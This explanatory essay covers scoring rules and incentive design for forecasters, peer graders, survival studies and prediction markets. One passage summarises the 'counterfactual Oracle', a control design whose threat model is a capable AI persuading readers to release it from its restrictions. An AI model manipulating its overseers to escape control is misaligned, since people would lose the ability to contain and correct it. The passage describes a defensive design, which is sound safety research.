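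Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests assistants that look up documents before answering, doesn't state one either. It applies a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%, without telling the assistants. The penalty can't influence their answers during the test, but the scores show how willing each product is to abstain in ordinary use.

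A single stated confidence can determine whether a model answers at each of many thresholds. Suppose there is a quiz for every threshold t between 0 and 1, in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) and a blank scores 0. A model that states a confidence of 0.7 enters every quiz with a threshold below 0.7 and leaves the others blank. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the quiz scores, with any non-negative weights for which the total is finite, gives a reward that meets their conditions. Weights of 2(1 − t) give exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. If a model states its confidence honestly, its expected score at that confidence is positive in every quiz it enters, so the expected reward for an honest attempt is never negative.

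Under that reward, a model has no reason to abstain. An answer with a 5% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.0025 and a blank gets nothing, so the model should guess and state a confidence of 0.05. Users can then ignore answers below whatever threshold suits them. If a developer wants the model to abstain below a threshold t, the reward for a blank should be t², the expected reward for an honest answer at that threshold. For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.5625.

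These rewards depend on the grader being able to tell an abstention from a wrong answer. Some questions can't be answered from the supplied material, and Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should respond to them with "not enough information" at full confidence or with a guess at almost no confidence.

### Skipped questions in forecasting tournaments

Entrants in a forecasting tournament may be free to choose which questions to answer, even though they don't write the questions. This choice doesn't weaken their incentive to report honestly on each question they answer, because they make it before reporting and it doesn't change how the platform scores the report. But choosing questions can make their total and average scores misleading.

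Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.95 on 50 questions and 0.5 on another 50. Under the Brier score 1 − (r − y)², honest reports average 0.95 on the first group and 0.75 on the second. If the platform ranks entrants by their average over the questions they answered, this forecaster can raise that average from 0.85 to 0.95 by skipping the second group. A rival who knows just as much and answers all 100 questions will rank lower.

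If the platform adds up the scores instead and counts a skipped question as zero, the constant in the scoring rule matters again. Under 1 − (r − y)², a forecaster raises the total mostly by answering many questions, while under −(r − y)² a forecaster does best by skipping every question whose answer is uncertain.

A platform can avoid both problems by scoring each skipped question as if the entrant had reported some default probability b. An honest forecast of p then earns (p − b)² more than skipping, on average, so answering honestly never lowers the expected score. With b = 0.5, a skipped yes-or-no question always scores 0.75. Entrants can still skip questions on which they have nothing to add to the default, which saves them work but does not improve their expected score.

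Another option is to subtract the other entrants' average score from each entrant's own and count a skipped question as zero. An entrant then gains by answering questions on which she expects to beat that average. But if she considers a question a toss-up and suspects that everyone else has already read the result, she expects to score 0.75 against their 1, so she does better to skip it. This rule suits a platform that wants forecasts only from people who think they know more than the rest, but not one that wants to compare all entrants on the same questions.

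## Random spot checks and inverse-probability weighting

A payer who cannot check every forecast can check a random sample. Suppose the payer checks each forecast against a verdict it trusts with the same probability π, pays the Brier score for those it checks, and pays a fixed amount for the others. By the constant-weight lemma, the best report is still p.

But a report that is off by d now lowers the expected payment by only π·d². If π = 0.05 and d = 0.2, the loss is 0.2% of the stake, or two cents on $10.

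Such small penalties may not give a forecaster enough reason to work on a forecast. Suppose a forecaster would say 0.5 without doing any work, but either 0.1 or 0.9 after an hour of reading. Reading raises the expected Brier score from 0.75 to 0.91. The forecaster's expected reward then rises by 0.16 of the stake if the payer checks every forecast, but by only 0.008 if it checks one in twenty. If the forecaster values the hour at 0.02 of the stake, the payer must check at least one forecast in eight, or keep checking one in twenty and make the stake two and a half times as large.

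### When the report affects the chance of a check

Payers often prefer to check confident claims, because people are more likely to act on them. Suppose a payer checks every report of 0.8 or more, never checks the rest, and pays 0 for an unchecked report. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.3 earns nothing by reporting it. If it reports 0.8, it expects to earn 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.54, so it has an incentive to overstate the probability.

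If unchecked reports earn 1 instead, the incentive reverses, and anyone who is less than certain does best by reporting below 0.8. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 expects 0.91 from an honest report but gets 1 for certain by reporting 0.79.

A flat payment of 0.84 for any report below 0.8 separates forecasters with beliefs below 0.8 from those with beliefs above it, because 0.84 is the expected payment for an honest report of 0.8. A forecaster with a belief p below 0.8 expects 0.36 + 0.6p from reporting 0.8, which is less than 0.84, and one with a belief above 0.8 does best to report it honestly. But all reports below 0.8 earn the same amount, so the payer learns only that the forecasters who make them have beliefs below 0.8.

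To get honest reports across the whole scale, the payer can use inverse-probability weighting. Let π(r) be the chance that it checks a report of r. It pays S(r, y)/π(r) if it checks the report and nothing if it doesn't. Whatever the outcome, the average payment over the random draw is

π(r) · S(r, y)/π(r) + (1 − π(r)) · 0 = S(r, y).

The forecaster therefore expects exactly what it would expect if the payer scored everything, and its best report is p.

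Suppose the payer checks half of the reports of 0.8 or more and a tenth of the others. Without weighting, a forecaster who believes 0.3 expects 0.1 × 0.79 = 0.079 from honestly reporting 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27 from reporting 0.8. With weighting, the payer multiplies the score of each checked report by two if the report is 0.8 or more and by ten otherwise, so the forecaster expects 0.79 from reporting 0.3 and 0.54 from reporting 0.8. Weighting also makes it harmless again to add a constant to the scoring rule, because the constant adds the same amount to the expected payment for every report.

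The proof requires π(r) to be above zero for every report r the forecaster might make, because weighting cannot correct for reports that are never checked. The forecaster must also not know the result of the draw when it reports. If it knew that the payer would not check, its report would not affect its payment. The draw must not depend on the outcome, unless the payer knows the chance of a check for each outcome and divides the score by that chance.

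The payer must also know π(r). As Boeken and colleagues point out, a payer who doesn't know it needs an unbiased estimate of the weight, 1/π(r), and it is unclear whether one exists. An unbiased estimate of π(r) is not enough. If the true rate is 0.1 and the payer's estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the estimate is right on average, but the average weight is 13.3 instead of 10. This would do no harm if every report's weight were inflated by the same factor, but if the factor varies with the report, the forecaster has a reason to move towards reports with inflated weights.

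### Sometimes taking the worse action

The same weighting works for a principal who takes one of several actions and sees only its result. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues divide the score by the principal's probability of taking that action.

The expert in the earlier example believed that A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1, and gained by reporting 0.05 for A. Randomising alone doesn't help much. If the principal takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time, honest reporting has an expected unweighted Brier score of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.77, while reporting 0.05 for A raises it to 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.87.

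With weighting, the principal divides the score by 0.9 if it takes the favoured action and by 0.1 if it takes the other. These divisors cancel the probabilities of taking each action, so the expert expects the full score for each forecast whichever action is favoured. Honest reports give an expected total of 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66. Reporting 0.05 for A still changes the decision, but it lowers the expected total by 0.45², to 1.46.

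The principal could instead pay only when it has ignored the forecasts and picked an action by lottery, as in the proposal to let conditional bets stand only in randomly chosen cases. If the lottery gives each action the same chance, the expert can't influence which forecast is scored, and the principal needs only a single multiplier. But this discards most of the evidence about the favoured action. In the example, an honest expert's payment would have the same average as under weighting, but a standard deviation of 3.4 instead of 2.6.

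Weighting also works in a market where experts take turns revising a public forecast and each earns the improvement in its score. Chen and colleagues describe a project manager choosing between two developers, whom the market gives a 60% and an 80% chance of finishing on time. An expert thinks the first figure should be 70% and agrees with the second. If the manager hires the developer with the higher forecast and cancels the bets on the other, correcting the first figure earns nothing. The expert profits only by also lowering the second figure below 70%, so that the manager hires the first developer. Under the weighted Brier score, the expert expects to gain 0.01 by correcting the first figure and to lose 0.012 by lowering the second from 80% to 69%, whichever developer the manager favors.

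### Why every action needs a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can strictly reward honesty in such a market without the random draw. Suppose two experts disagree only about action C, which the principal will certainly not take. No payment can depend on what C would have led to, so any given set of reports has the same expected payment for both experts. The same reports are therefore best for both, and at least one expert has no strict incentive to be honest about C. The decision rule must therefore have *full support*, meaning that it gives every action a probability above zero.

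For a single expert whose forecast determines the decision, Chen and colleagues (2014) find schemes that sometimes give an action no chance of being chosen and still make honesty strictly best. But any forecast that leads to an action having no chance is arbitrarily close to forecasts that give every action a chance, so they doubt that this exception has practical use.

They compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each student's exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the graded question's mark by the chance that it was picked.

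The principal can choose the probabilities after reading the final forecasts, as long as all of them are above zero. It then makes the draw and weights the payment accordingly. The experts need only believe that it will do this.

### What full support costs

In the two-action example, the principal succeeds 46% of the time instead of 50%, because it takes B in one decision out of ten. It can take B less often, but then it must pay more when it does. The expert's average payment is 1.66 in every row of this table.

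| Chance of taking B | Overall chance of success | Payment if the principal takes B and it fails | Standard deviation of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 49.6% | 99 | 9.3 |
| 0.1% | 49.96% | 990 | 30 |

The worst-case payment grows without limit as the chance of taking B approaches zero, so the principal's budget determines how rarely it can take a bad action. To find the minimum chance for each action, Chen and colleagues take the most that its forecasts could cost before weighting and divide it by the budget. If that cost is 1 and the budget is 50, each action needs at least a 2% chance. With ten actions, the principal can take its favourite 82% of the time. With a hundred actions, the minimum chances add up to 200%, so it cannot run the scheme.

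Large, rare payments also matter to an expert who dislikes risk. Suppose the expert values a payment at its square root, so four times the money is worth only twice as much. In the 90/10 example, the expert then does better by reporting about 0.25 for both actions, with B just ahead, than with any reports that leave A ahead (an expected utility of 1.15 against 1.12). A payment that arrives nine times in ten is worth more to this expert than a larger one with the same average that arrives one time in ten, so the expert again wants the principal to favour the predictable action.

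The principal can reduce the risk by paying a fixed 2 and deducting the weighted loss, (r − y)²/π, for the action it takes. The average payment is still 1.66, but the standard deviation in the 90/10 case falls from 2.6 to 0.8. However, if the principal takes B and it succeeds, the deduction is 0.81/0.1 = 8.1 and the expert owes 6.1. An expert who can't or needn't pay it doesn't face the full penalty, and the guarantee fails. In a market, traders would have to put up large sums in advance, which Chen and colleagues list among the obstacles to using their design.

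They also doubt that anyone would carry out the draw. After learning that one developer is probably slower, the project manager must still be willing to hire that developer now and then, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". If experts expect the manager to ignore an inconvenient draw, they expect some forecasts to go untested, and they can again gain by steering the manager's choice. The problem is worst for large, one-off decisions, where the manager loses most by following the draw and has no later decisions in which a reputation for following it would help.

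### Spot checks in peer grading

Random checks are more credible when the payer only has to examine some of the work more closely. For example, students in large courses often grade one another's assignments, and a teaching assistant can regrade a sample. The main difficulty is getting students to read the work carefully.

*Peer prediction* can motivate students without an assistant by rewarding each one according to how the grades they give compare with those of classmates. If everyone else reads carefully, a student does best to read carefully too. But Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, note that students can also agree by grading on something they see at a glance, such as an essay's length or formatting. They prove that any mechanism that relies only on students' reports, and doesn't assume knowledge of how those reports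 are distributed, will in some classes leave every student better off if they all glance than if they all read carefully.

Adding spot checks can fix this, and Gao and colleagues found that the checks work better without peer prediction. In their simpler scheme, a student is rewarded for agreeing with the assistant when there is a check and receives a fixed reward when there isn't. This scheme needed no more trusted grades than any of the hybrids of checks and peer prediction they examined, even though the hybrids also use the information in classmates' grades. It also gave a stronger incentive. Careful grading is best for a student in the simpler scheme whatever the others do.

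For example, suppose half the essays are good, the assistant is always right, and a careful student is right 90% of the time. A grade that matches the assistant's earns a reward of 1, and careful reading takes effort worth 0.1. A student who instead grades on a visible feature unrelated to quality matches the assistant half the time. Under the simple scheme, careful reading is worthwhile if π × (0.9 − 0.5) is at least 0.1, so the assistant must check at least a quarter of the grades.

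Suppose that unchecked students earn 1 for matching a classmate. If everyone glances at the same feature, they always match. A student who reads carefully while the others glance matches them only half the time, so the checks must make up for the lost matches as well as the effort, which requires a check rate of 67%. A weaker goal is to make students better off when they all read carefully than when they all glance. Careful students match each other 82% of the time, still less often than students who glance, so even this goal requires a check rate of 48%.

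Their comparison covers every peer-prediction method they knew of that needs no prior knowledge of the grade distribution, though the proof for some of them requires a symmetric scoring rule. It also assumes that rewards cost the instructor nothing, which is reasonable for course marks but not for wages. They report that the simple scheme had worked well over three years in a large class.

### Checking some grades more than others

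Gao and colleagues checked every grade at the same rate and left open whether varying the rate would save work. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) shows that varying it does save work in a model with two possible grades, where students earn a reward if their grade is checked and matches the assistant's, and nothing if it isn't checked.

In one of their examples, 80% of assignments are good, and both students and the assistant judge an assignment correctly 90% of the time. The reward for a match is worth 25 times the effort of reading. A student who always says "good" without reading would match the assistant 74% of the time, so if every grade is equally likely to be checked, the rate must be at least 50% to make reading worthwhile. The optimal scheme checks only about 10% of "good" grades but 29% of "bad" ones. Always saying "good"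 and always saying "bad" then earn the same small amount, since "good" matches more often but "bad" is checked more often.

With three students per assignment, the assistant has to grade 18% of the assignments instead of 50%. With ten students the figure is 23%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one student who says "bad".

This scheme deliberately leaves the scores unweighted. Rewarding a match is not a proper scoring rule, because it favours the more common grade, and the unequal check rates cancel that advantage. If the instructor divided the rewards by the check rates, the advantage would return. Always saying "good" would then earn 74% of the reward for a match on average, and always saying "bad" 26%. Reading would earn only slightly more than always saying "good", at 78% after subtracting the cost of the effort.

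Zarkoob and colleagues also prove that each student's check rate should depend only on the grade that student gives, even though classmates' grades contain information about the assignment. As a result, the assistant sometimes grades an assignment to check one student while the instructor ignores that grade when rewarding another. Using it for everyone would raise the check rate for "good" grades and make the lazy strategy more attractive, so the instructor would need more trusted grades overall.

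### People who leave a study early

Medical researchers often need to score forecasts of whether patients will survive for a given time, but some patients leave the study before then. Statisticians call these patients' survival times *censored*. Researchers don't choose which outcomes go unobserved, but they can estimate the chance that a patient is still under observation at a given time and weight each score they can compute by the inverse of that chance. Erika Graf and colleagues introduced this version of the Brier score in 1999.

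Suppose 1,000 similar patients enter a study and 200 die in the first six months. Half of the 800 survivors then leave for reasons unrelated to their health. Of the 400 who remain, 100 die in the next six months and 300 survive the year. Researchers know the one-year outcome for 600 patients, of whom 300 died, so an unweighted score favours a forecast of 50%. The true risk is 40%, because 100 of the 400 who left also died.

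The weighted score counts each early death once, since every patient was under observation then. It counts each later death and each survivor twice, since only half of those patients remained under observation. This gives 200 + 200 = 400 deaths and 600 survivors, so the best forecast is 40%. Unlike in a simple spot check, the weight depends on the outcome, but dividing each patient's score by the chance of seeing that patient's outcome still restores the full score. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) gives the general proof.

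Inverse-probability weighting requires every patient to have some chance of remaining under observation until the date in question. If a study closes six months after a patient joins, researchers can learn that patient's one-year outcome only if the patient dies before the study closes. When the weights reflect the closing date exactly, the forecast that scores best for such patients is certain death. Using the average dropout rate instead can also mislead, because patients who joined recently may differ from those who joined earlier.

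Kvamme and Borgan encountered this problem with data on when customers of the music service KKBox cancel their subscriptions. One of their models dropped customers whose outcome was unknown, which biased it towards predicting cancellation. Under the usual weights, it scored better at long horizons than a model that handled those customers properly. Weights that accounted for customers' characteristics reversed the order at most horizons, but not the longest. Their solution is to score only customers who joined early enough for the outcome to be known either way. This is the same principle as keeping only forecasting questions whose scheduled resolution date has passed.

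The weighted Brier score may not be proper if the chance of leaving depends on patients' characteristics and the estimated weights don't account for this, according to *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021). A few people with very large weights can dominate the result, so Kvamme and Borgan cap the weights at 100, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias. For scores averaged over a range of dates, *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) suggests stopping at about the 80th percentile of follow-up and testing on at least 50 to 100 people.

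The definition of the weighted Brier score requires researchers to count people who would never have the event and never leave the study as survivors. If researchers do this and use the correct weights, the score is not biased and the proof by Kvamme and Borgan holds. Zobolas and colleagues also argue that the score is improper when there are such people, even with the correct weights, but their formula leaves these people out of the expected score.

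*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives the weighted Brier score in a different way. It applies the same censoring to the forecast as to the data, which turns a forecast of survival time into a forecast of what researchers will see, and then scores that forecast. The resulting score is proper if the chance of leaving the study is unrelated to survival among people with the same recorded characteristics. It can reward accuracy only over the period in which researchers had some chance of observing people.

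The method also requires the weights to be the same for every forecast under comparison. Some existing methods calculate the weights from the forecast itself, which lets a forecast influence how much its own errors count. In the paper's simulations, such weights sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one, while fixed weights ranked the true forecast first.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

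A random draw can also remove a forecaster's influence over the event. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an Oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. It could still affect the world through what people do after reading its answers. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the system is extremely capable and that some answer would persuade people to release it from its restrictions.

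Their *counterfactual Oracle* has a small, fixed chance of an "erasure" each time it answers. If an erasure happens, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the Oracle with a proper score. Otherwise, the Oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read the answer.

The Oracle's reward therefore depends only on cases where its answer influences nobody. It does best by reporting the probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers. The chance of an erasure is the same for every answer, so the score needs no weighting. A newspaper's AI that maximised its reward under this scheme would report how likely a bank run would be if no forecast were published, instead of trying to cause one.

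Readers may not want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without publicity, a company's profit was a fixed number. If people read the forecast, the profit became 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without publicity made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. A public forecast for this company would have to be 10.5 to come true. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts but stayed high when people did.

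A forecast of what would happen if nobody heard it is useful as a warning, because it tells people what they need to prevent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks wants the predictions to be self-defeating, so that people act on them and keep them from coming true.

The design relies on an automatic grader that the Oracle's answer can't manipulate, and on people doing without an answer after an erasure. If they asked a second Oracle the same question, the first would have to account for the effects of the second's answer. People must also be able to observe the outcome in erased cases. A forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors would still test the treatment after an erasure. As with taking the worse action, people have to accept an occasional loss to keep the Oracle honest in its other forecasts.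 They will be most tempted to look at an erased answer when the question is urgent.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the AI uses for planning, so people can read every answer. However, the accuracy of the forecasts is then limited by how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

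## Long delays before resolution

A forecast about 2050 can't be checked, even at random, until the outcome is known decades from now. The payer can promise to pay then, but most people value a distant payment less than an immediate one.

Suppose a forecaster discounts the future at 10% a year, so that it values $1.10 in a year the same as $1 now. A payment due in five years is then worth 62% of its face value today, and one due in thirty years is worth 6%. If the payment date depends on neither the report nor the outcome, this discount is a constant weight and the best report is still p.

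The delay does weaken the incentive to work. In the earlier example, an hour of reading raised the expected Brier score by 0.16 of the stake, and the forecaster valued the hour at 0.02 of the stake. Even if the payer scores every forecast, at a discount rate of 10% the hour is worth spending only if payment comes within about 22 years.

### When yes settles sooner than no

Delay biases the report if its length depends on the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance. A yes would settle after one year and a no after five, and the payer pays as soon as the question settles. At 10% a year, the weights are 1/1.1 = 0.909 for a yes and 1/1.1⁵ = 0.621 for a no. The formula for outcome-dependent scoring then gives a best report of

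0.3 × 0.909 / (0.3 × 0.909 + 0.7 × 0.621) = 0.39.

Only the four-year gap between the payments matters, because delaying both by another year would shrink both weights in the same proportion. A forecaster with a discount rate of 4% would report 0.33, and one with a rate of 25% would report 0.51. If a yes were equally likely to come at any moment in the five years, the forecaster with a 10% rate would report 0.35.

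A gain of only about 0.005 of the stake is enough to move the forecaster's report from 0.30 to 0.39.

The payer can remove the bias by holding every payment until the deadline, even when a yes arrives early, which makes both weights 0.621. It can instead pay at settlement and add interest for the wait, but this removes the bias completely only if the interest rate matches the forecaster's discount rate, which the payer rarely knows. Interest of 4% would lower the report from 0.39 to 0.35.

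### Why market prices lean towards 50%

Unlike a scored forecaster, who puts up no money, a trader pays for a contract today and can't use that money elsewhere until she sells the contract or the market resolves. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and thinks it is worth 60. She expects to gain 10 cents whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years. But over five years, a bond paying 4% would earn nearly 11 cents on the same 50 cents, with much less risk. She may therefore not buy the contract, even though she thinks it is underpriced.

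A long delay affects the two sides of a bet unequally. When a Yes contract costs 20 cents, a No contract costs 80, so betting on No ties up four times as much money. Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012) identified this asymmetry as a source of bias.

Suppose traders can earn 5% elsewhere before the market resolves. A trader will then buy Yes at 20 cents only if she thinks it is worth more than 21 cents, because she needs a gain of 1 cent to match that return. She will buy No at 80 cents only if she thinks Yes is worth less than 16 cents, because she needs a gain of 4 cents. The price can therefore be up to 4 cents too high or 1 cent too low before anyone has a reason to correct it. At a price of 80 cents, it can be up to 4 cents too low or 1 cent too high. In both cases, the price can be further off towards 50% than away from it.

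Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the same range from traders' impatience. Let x be the price of Yes, and let g be the amount a trader wants back at resolution for each dollar spent now. The trader stays out of the market if her belief lies between

1 − g(1 − x) and gx.

Page and Clemen call this the no-trade region. Its width is g − 1 at every price, so it grows with the delay. Most of it lies above the price when the price is over 50%, and below the price when the price is under 50%.

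At a price of 80 cents, delay drives out buyers of Yes over a range of beliefs four times as wide as the range for buyers of No. This difference alone does not move the price in the model, because each buyer of No spends a fixed budget on contracts that cost a quarter as much, so losing one removes four times as many contracts from the market as losing a buyer of Yes. If traders' beliefs were evenly spread around the price, the two losses would cancel.

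For a favourite, however, limited budgets already keep the price between 50% and the median belief, so more traders usually hold beliefs just above the price than just below it. Delay therefore removes more demand than supply, and the price falls further below the median belief. For a long shot, the same process raises the price.

A question that can settle early only as a yes causes an even larger problem in a market. Suppose all traders agree on the 30% chance from the earlier example and want a return of 10% a year. A Yes contract is worth 0.3/1.1 = 27 cents to them, and a No contract is worth 0.7/1.1⁵ = 43 cents. They will buy Yes only at 27 cents or less, and bet against it only when it costs at least 57 cents. The price could stay anywhere in between because no one would have a reason to trade.

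### A contract on the Second Coming

In 2025, the prediction market Polymarket offered a contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ returned by the end of the year. Early in the year, Yes cost about 3 cents. A trader who was certain this wouldn't happen could buy No for 97 cents and collect $1 in December, a return of 3.1%. But one-year US Treasury bills paid about 4%, so she had no financial reason to push the price of Yes below 3.8 cents.

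Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that traders staked about $3.3 million over the year on whether Christ would return, most of it on No.

The return on Treasury bills explains why few people bet against Yes, but not why anyone bought it. The buyers may have been betting that other traders would need cash. Suppose a trader has 97 cents tied up in a No contract and sees a much better bet on the New York mayoral election in November. He might sell No for 95 cents to free the money. Someone who bought Yes for 3 cents can then sell it for 5, for a profit of two thirds, even though neither trader expects the Second Coming.

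Other motives may have helped keep the price up. Polymarket rewarded traders for posting offers on both sides of a market, and some people may have bought as a joke or out of religious belief.

In this case readers can correct the price with common sense. But if the question were about a nuclear accident, they could not tell from a price of 3 cents whether traders thought the chance was 3% or 0.1%.

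### Evidence from real markets

Page and Clemen tested their theory on 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on the prediction market Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. This bias of prices towards 50% was stronger when a contract had more than 100 days left than when it was closer to expiry.

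Buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below would have returned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data. A trader with a 25% discount rate would have gained nothing from this strategy, so impatient traders had little reason to correct the prices.

Delay is probably only part of the cause. Page and Clemen's model predicts that no one will pay more than 1/g for a contract, which is about 95 cents if traders want a 5% return by resolution. Yet people did trade above that limit in long-dated markets, and prices close to 0 and 1 were well calibrated. Page and Clemen suggest that the only traders left at those extremes may be those who enjoy gambling or want to influence the displayed price. They also note that prices might improve near expiry because traders have more information by then.

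More recent data show a similar bias even when the wait is short. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined more than 300,000 prices on the US prediction market Kalshi, all from the last ten days before a market closed. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Waiting ten days costs a trader with a 10% discount rate only about 0.3% of the stake, so delay can't explain a loss that large. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

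### Paying interest on bets

If lost returns cause part of the bias, a platform can reduce it by paying interest on open positions. Suppose traders want 10% over a year and a Yes contract costs 80 cents. Without interest, traders who put the probability between 78% and 88% won't bet. If the platform pays 4% on the value of the position and the price doesn't change, traders need only the other 6% from the bet, and that range shrinks to about 79% to 85%. The range disappears if the interest rate matches the return traders want.

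Intrade paid interest, though only on balances above $20,000, and its long-dated prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that a bank rate may be too low to compensate skilled traders for locking up their money. A trader who expects to make 2% on each trade could earn about 10% from five trades in a row, but not with money tied up in one long bet.

Platforms now pay interest more widely. Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced a rate of 4.05% on cash and open positions starting in October 2024. The rate has varied since. An undated Kalshi help page lists 3.50%, and Maresca gives 3.25% for February 2026.

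Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a variable interest rate of 4%. According to Digital Money Box's *Polymarket Lures Bettors With Highest 4% Yield Amid Kalshi’s Weekly Volume Surge*, the rate applied only to certain political and geopolitical markets, such as the 2028 US presidential race. A long bet on any other market would still tie up money without earning interest.

Both platforms calculate interest on a position's current value. If a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250, not the $500 she paid.

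Antweiler proposed going further by investing traders' money in portfolios that suit their attitudes to risk. Warren Buffett did something similar with a ten-year charity wager on the Long Bets website. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the $640,000 went into a US Treasury bond, which was worth $1 million by 2012, and then into shares of Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. Participants in an ordinary Long Bets wager still give up part of the return, because half of the investment growth goes to the foundation that runs the site.

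Investing the stakes in shares can introduce another bias. Suppose traders think there is a 30% chance of a recession, and that a stock fund will be worth half as much in a recession as without one. A contract that pays one unit of the fund if there is a recession is then worth 0.3 × 1/(0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2) ≈ 0.18 units. This price understates the 30% chance because the contract pays out only in a recession, when the fund is worth less.

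### An experiment with simulated traders

Maresca tested interest payments with traders run by GPT-5.2, a large language model. Each of the 400 sessions had ten traders with $10,000 each, who could bet on an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Each trader saw 200 random draws made with that probability and then traded for ten rounds. The event resolved after four days or two years. Traders could also put money into a safe asset paying about 4% a year or a riskier one with an expected return of about 10%. In half the sessions, their contracts earned interest at the safe asset's rate.

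| Average at the end of trading | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Gap between price and traders' average estimate (points) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Gap between best buying and selling offers (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

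Without interest, the longer delay raised the average error of the final price by 0.72 percentage points. Interest removed 0.60 points of that increase, or about 83%. This estimate is imprecise. When Maresca averaged the errors over all ten rounds, the delay added only 0.32 points and interest had no statistically significant effect. Interest had a much clearer effect on participation, raising the share of wealth that traders held in contracts from 17% to 62% for two-year bets.

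Maresca's 0.72-point "bias" is a rise in the size of errors in either direction, so it doesn't show that prices leaned towards 50%. The average lean cannot exceed the average size of the errors, which was 2.8 points in the worst case. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted a larger lean of about 6 points, with an event that has a 5% chance trading at about 11 cents.

Simulated traders can help isolate the effect of delay, because long waits in real markets usually come with less information. Maresca gave simulated traders the same information for both delays and recorded their estimates. Prices moved further from those estimates when the wait was long, which is what one would expect if the cost of waiting discourages traders from correcting prices.

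The size of the effect may not carry over to people. Maresca told the models to maximise their final wealth and assigned them medium or high tolerance for risk, leaving out cautious traders because they rarely bet in pilot runs. All trading took place at the start, so no trader could need cash halfway through the two years, as holders of No contracts on Polymarket might. Real traders may also want to reuse the same money for one bet after another, which the experiment did not allow.

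### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Some questions have no usable outcome. A forecast about the next hundred years resolves too late to pay the forecaster, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and rewarding each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median forecast.

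This method requires no outcome, so the organizer can ask directly what would happen if a government imposed a mask mandate immediately. This avoids the misleading correlations of conditional markets. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for long-range forecasts and for judging ways to reduce catastrophic risks.

The hope is that forecasters who can't coordinate will aim for the truth because they expect others to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. But a convenient answer can also be a Schelling point.

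Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all expect each other to give one of these answers, none of them gains by giving a different one.

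The proposed solution is to include a forecaster who will always work carefully. If the other two know this, expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, and consider the prize large enough, their best choice is to work carefully too. The organizer must therefore convince the forecasters that at least one of them always works carefully.

Even diligent forecasters may hold back private information if their payment falls with the squared distance between their reports. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each receives a private clue that is right 80% of the time. One sees a clue pointing to yes, so her belief rises to 0.8. She expects the other clue to agree with hers 68% of the time, so she expects an honest partner to report 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61 on average. Her expected payment is therefore highest if she reports 0.61 instead of 0.8.

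But her partner can reason the same way, which lowers her best report to 0.54, and then further. In equilibrium, both ignore their clues and report the same number. If both cared as much about accuracy as about matching, they would give their clues some weight, and she would report 0.68.

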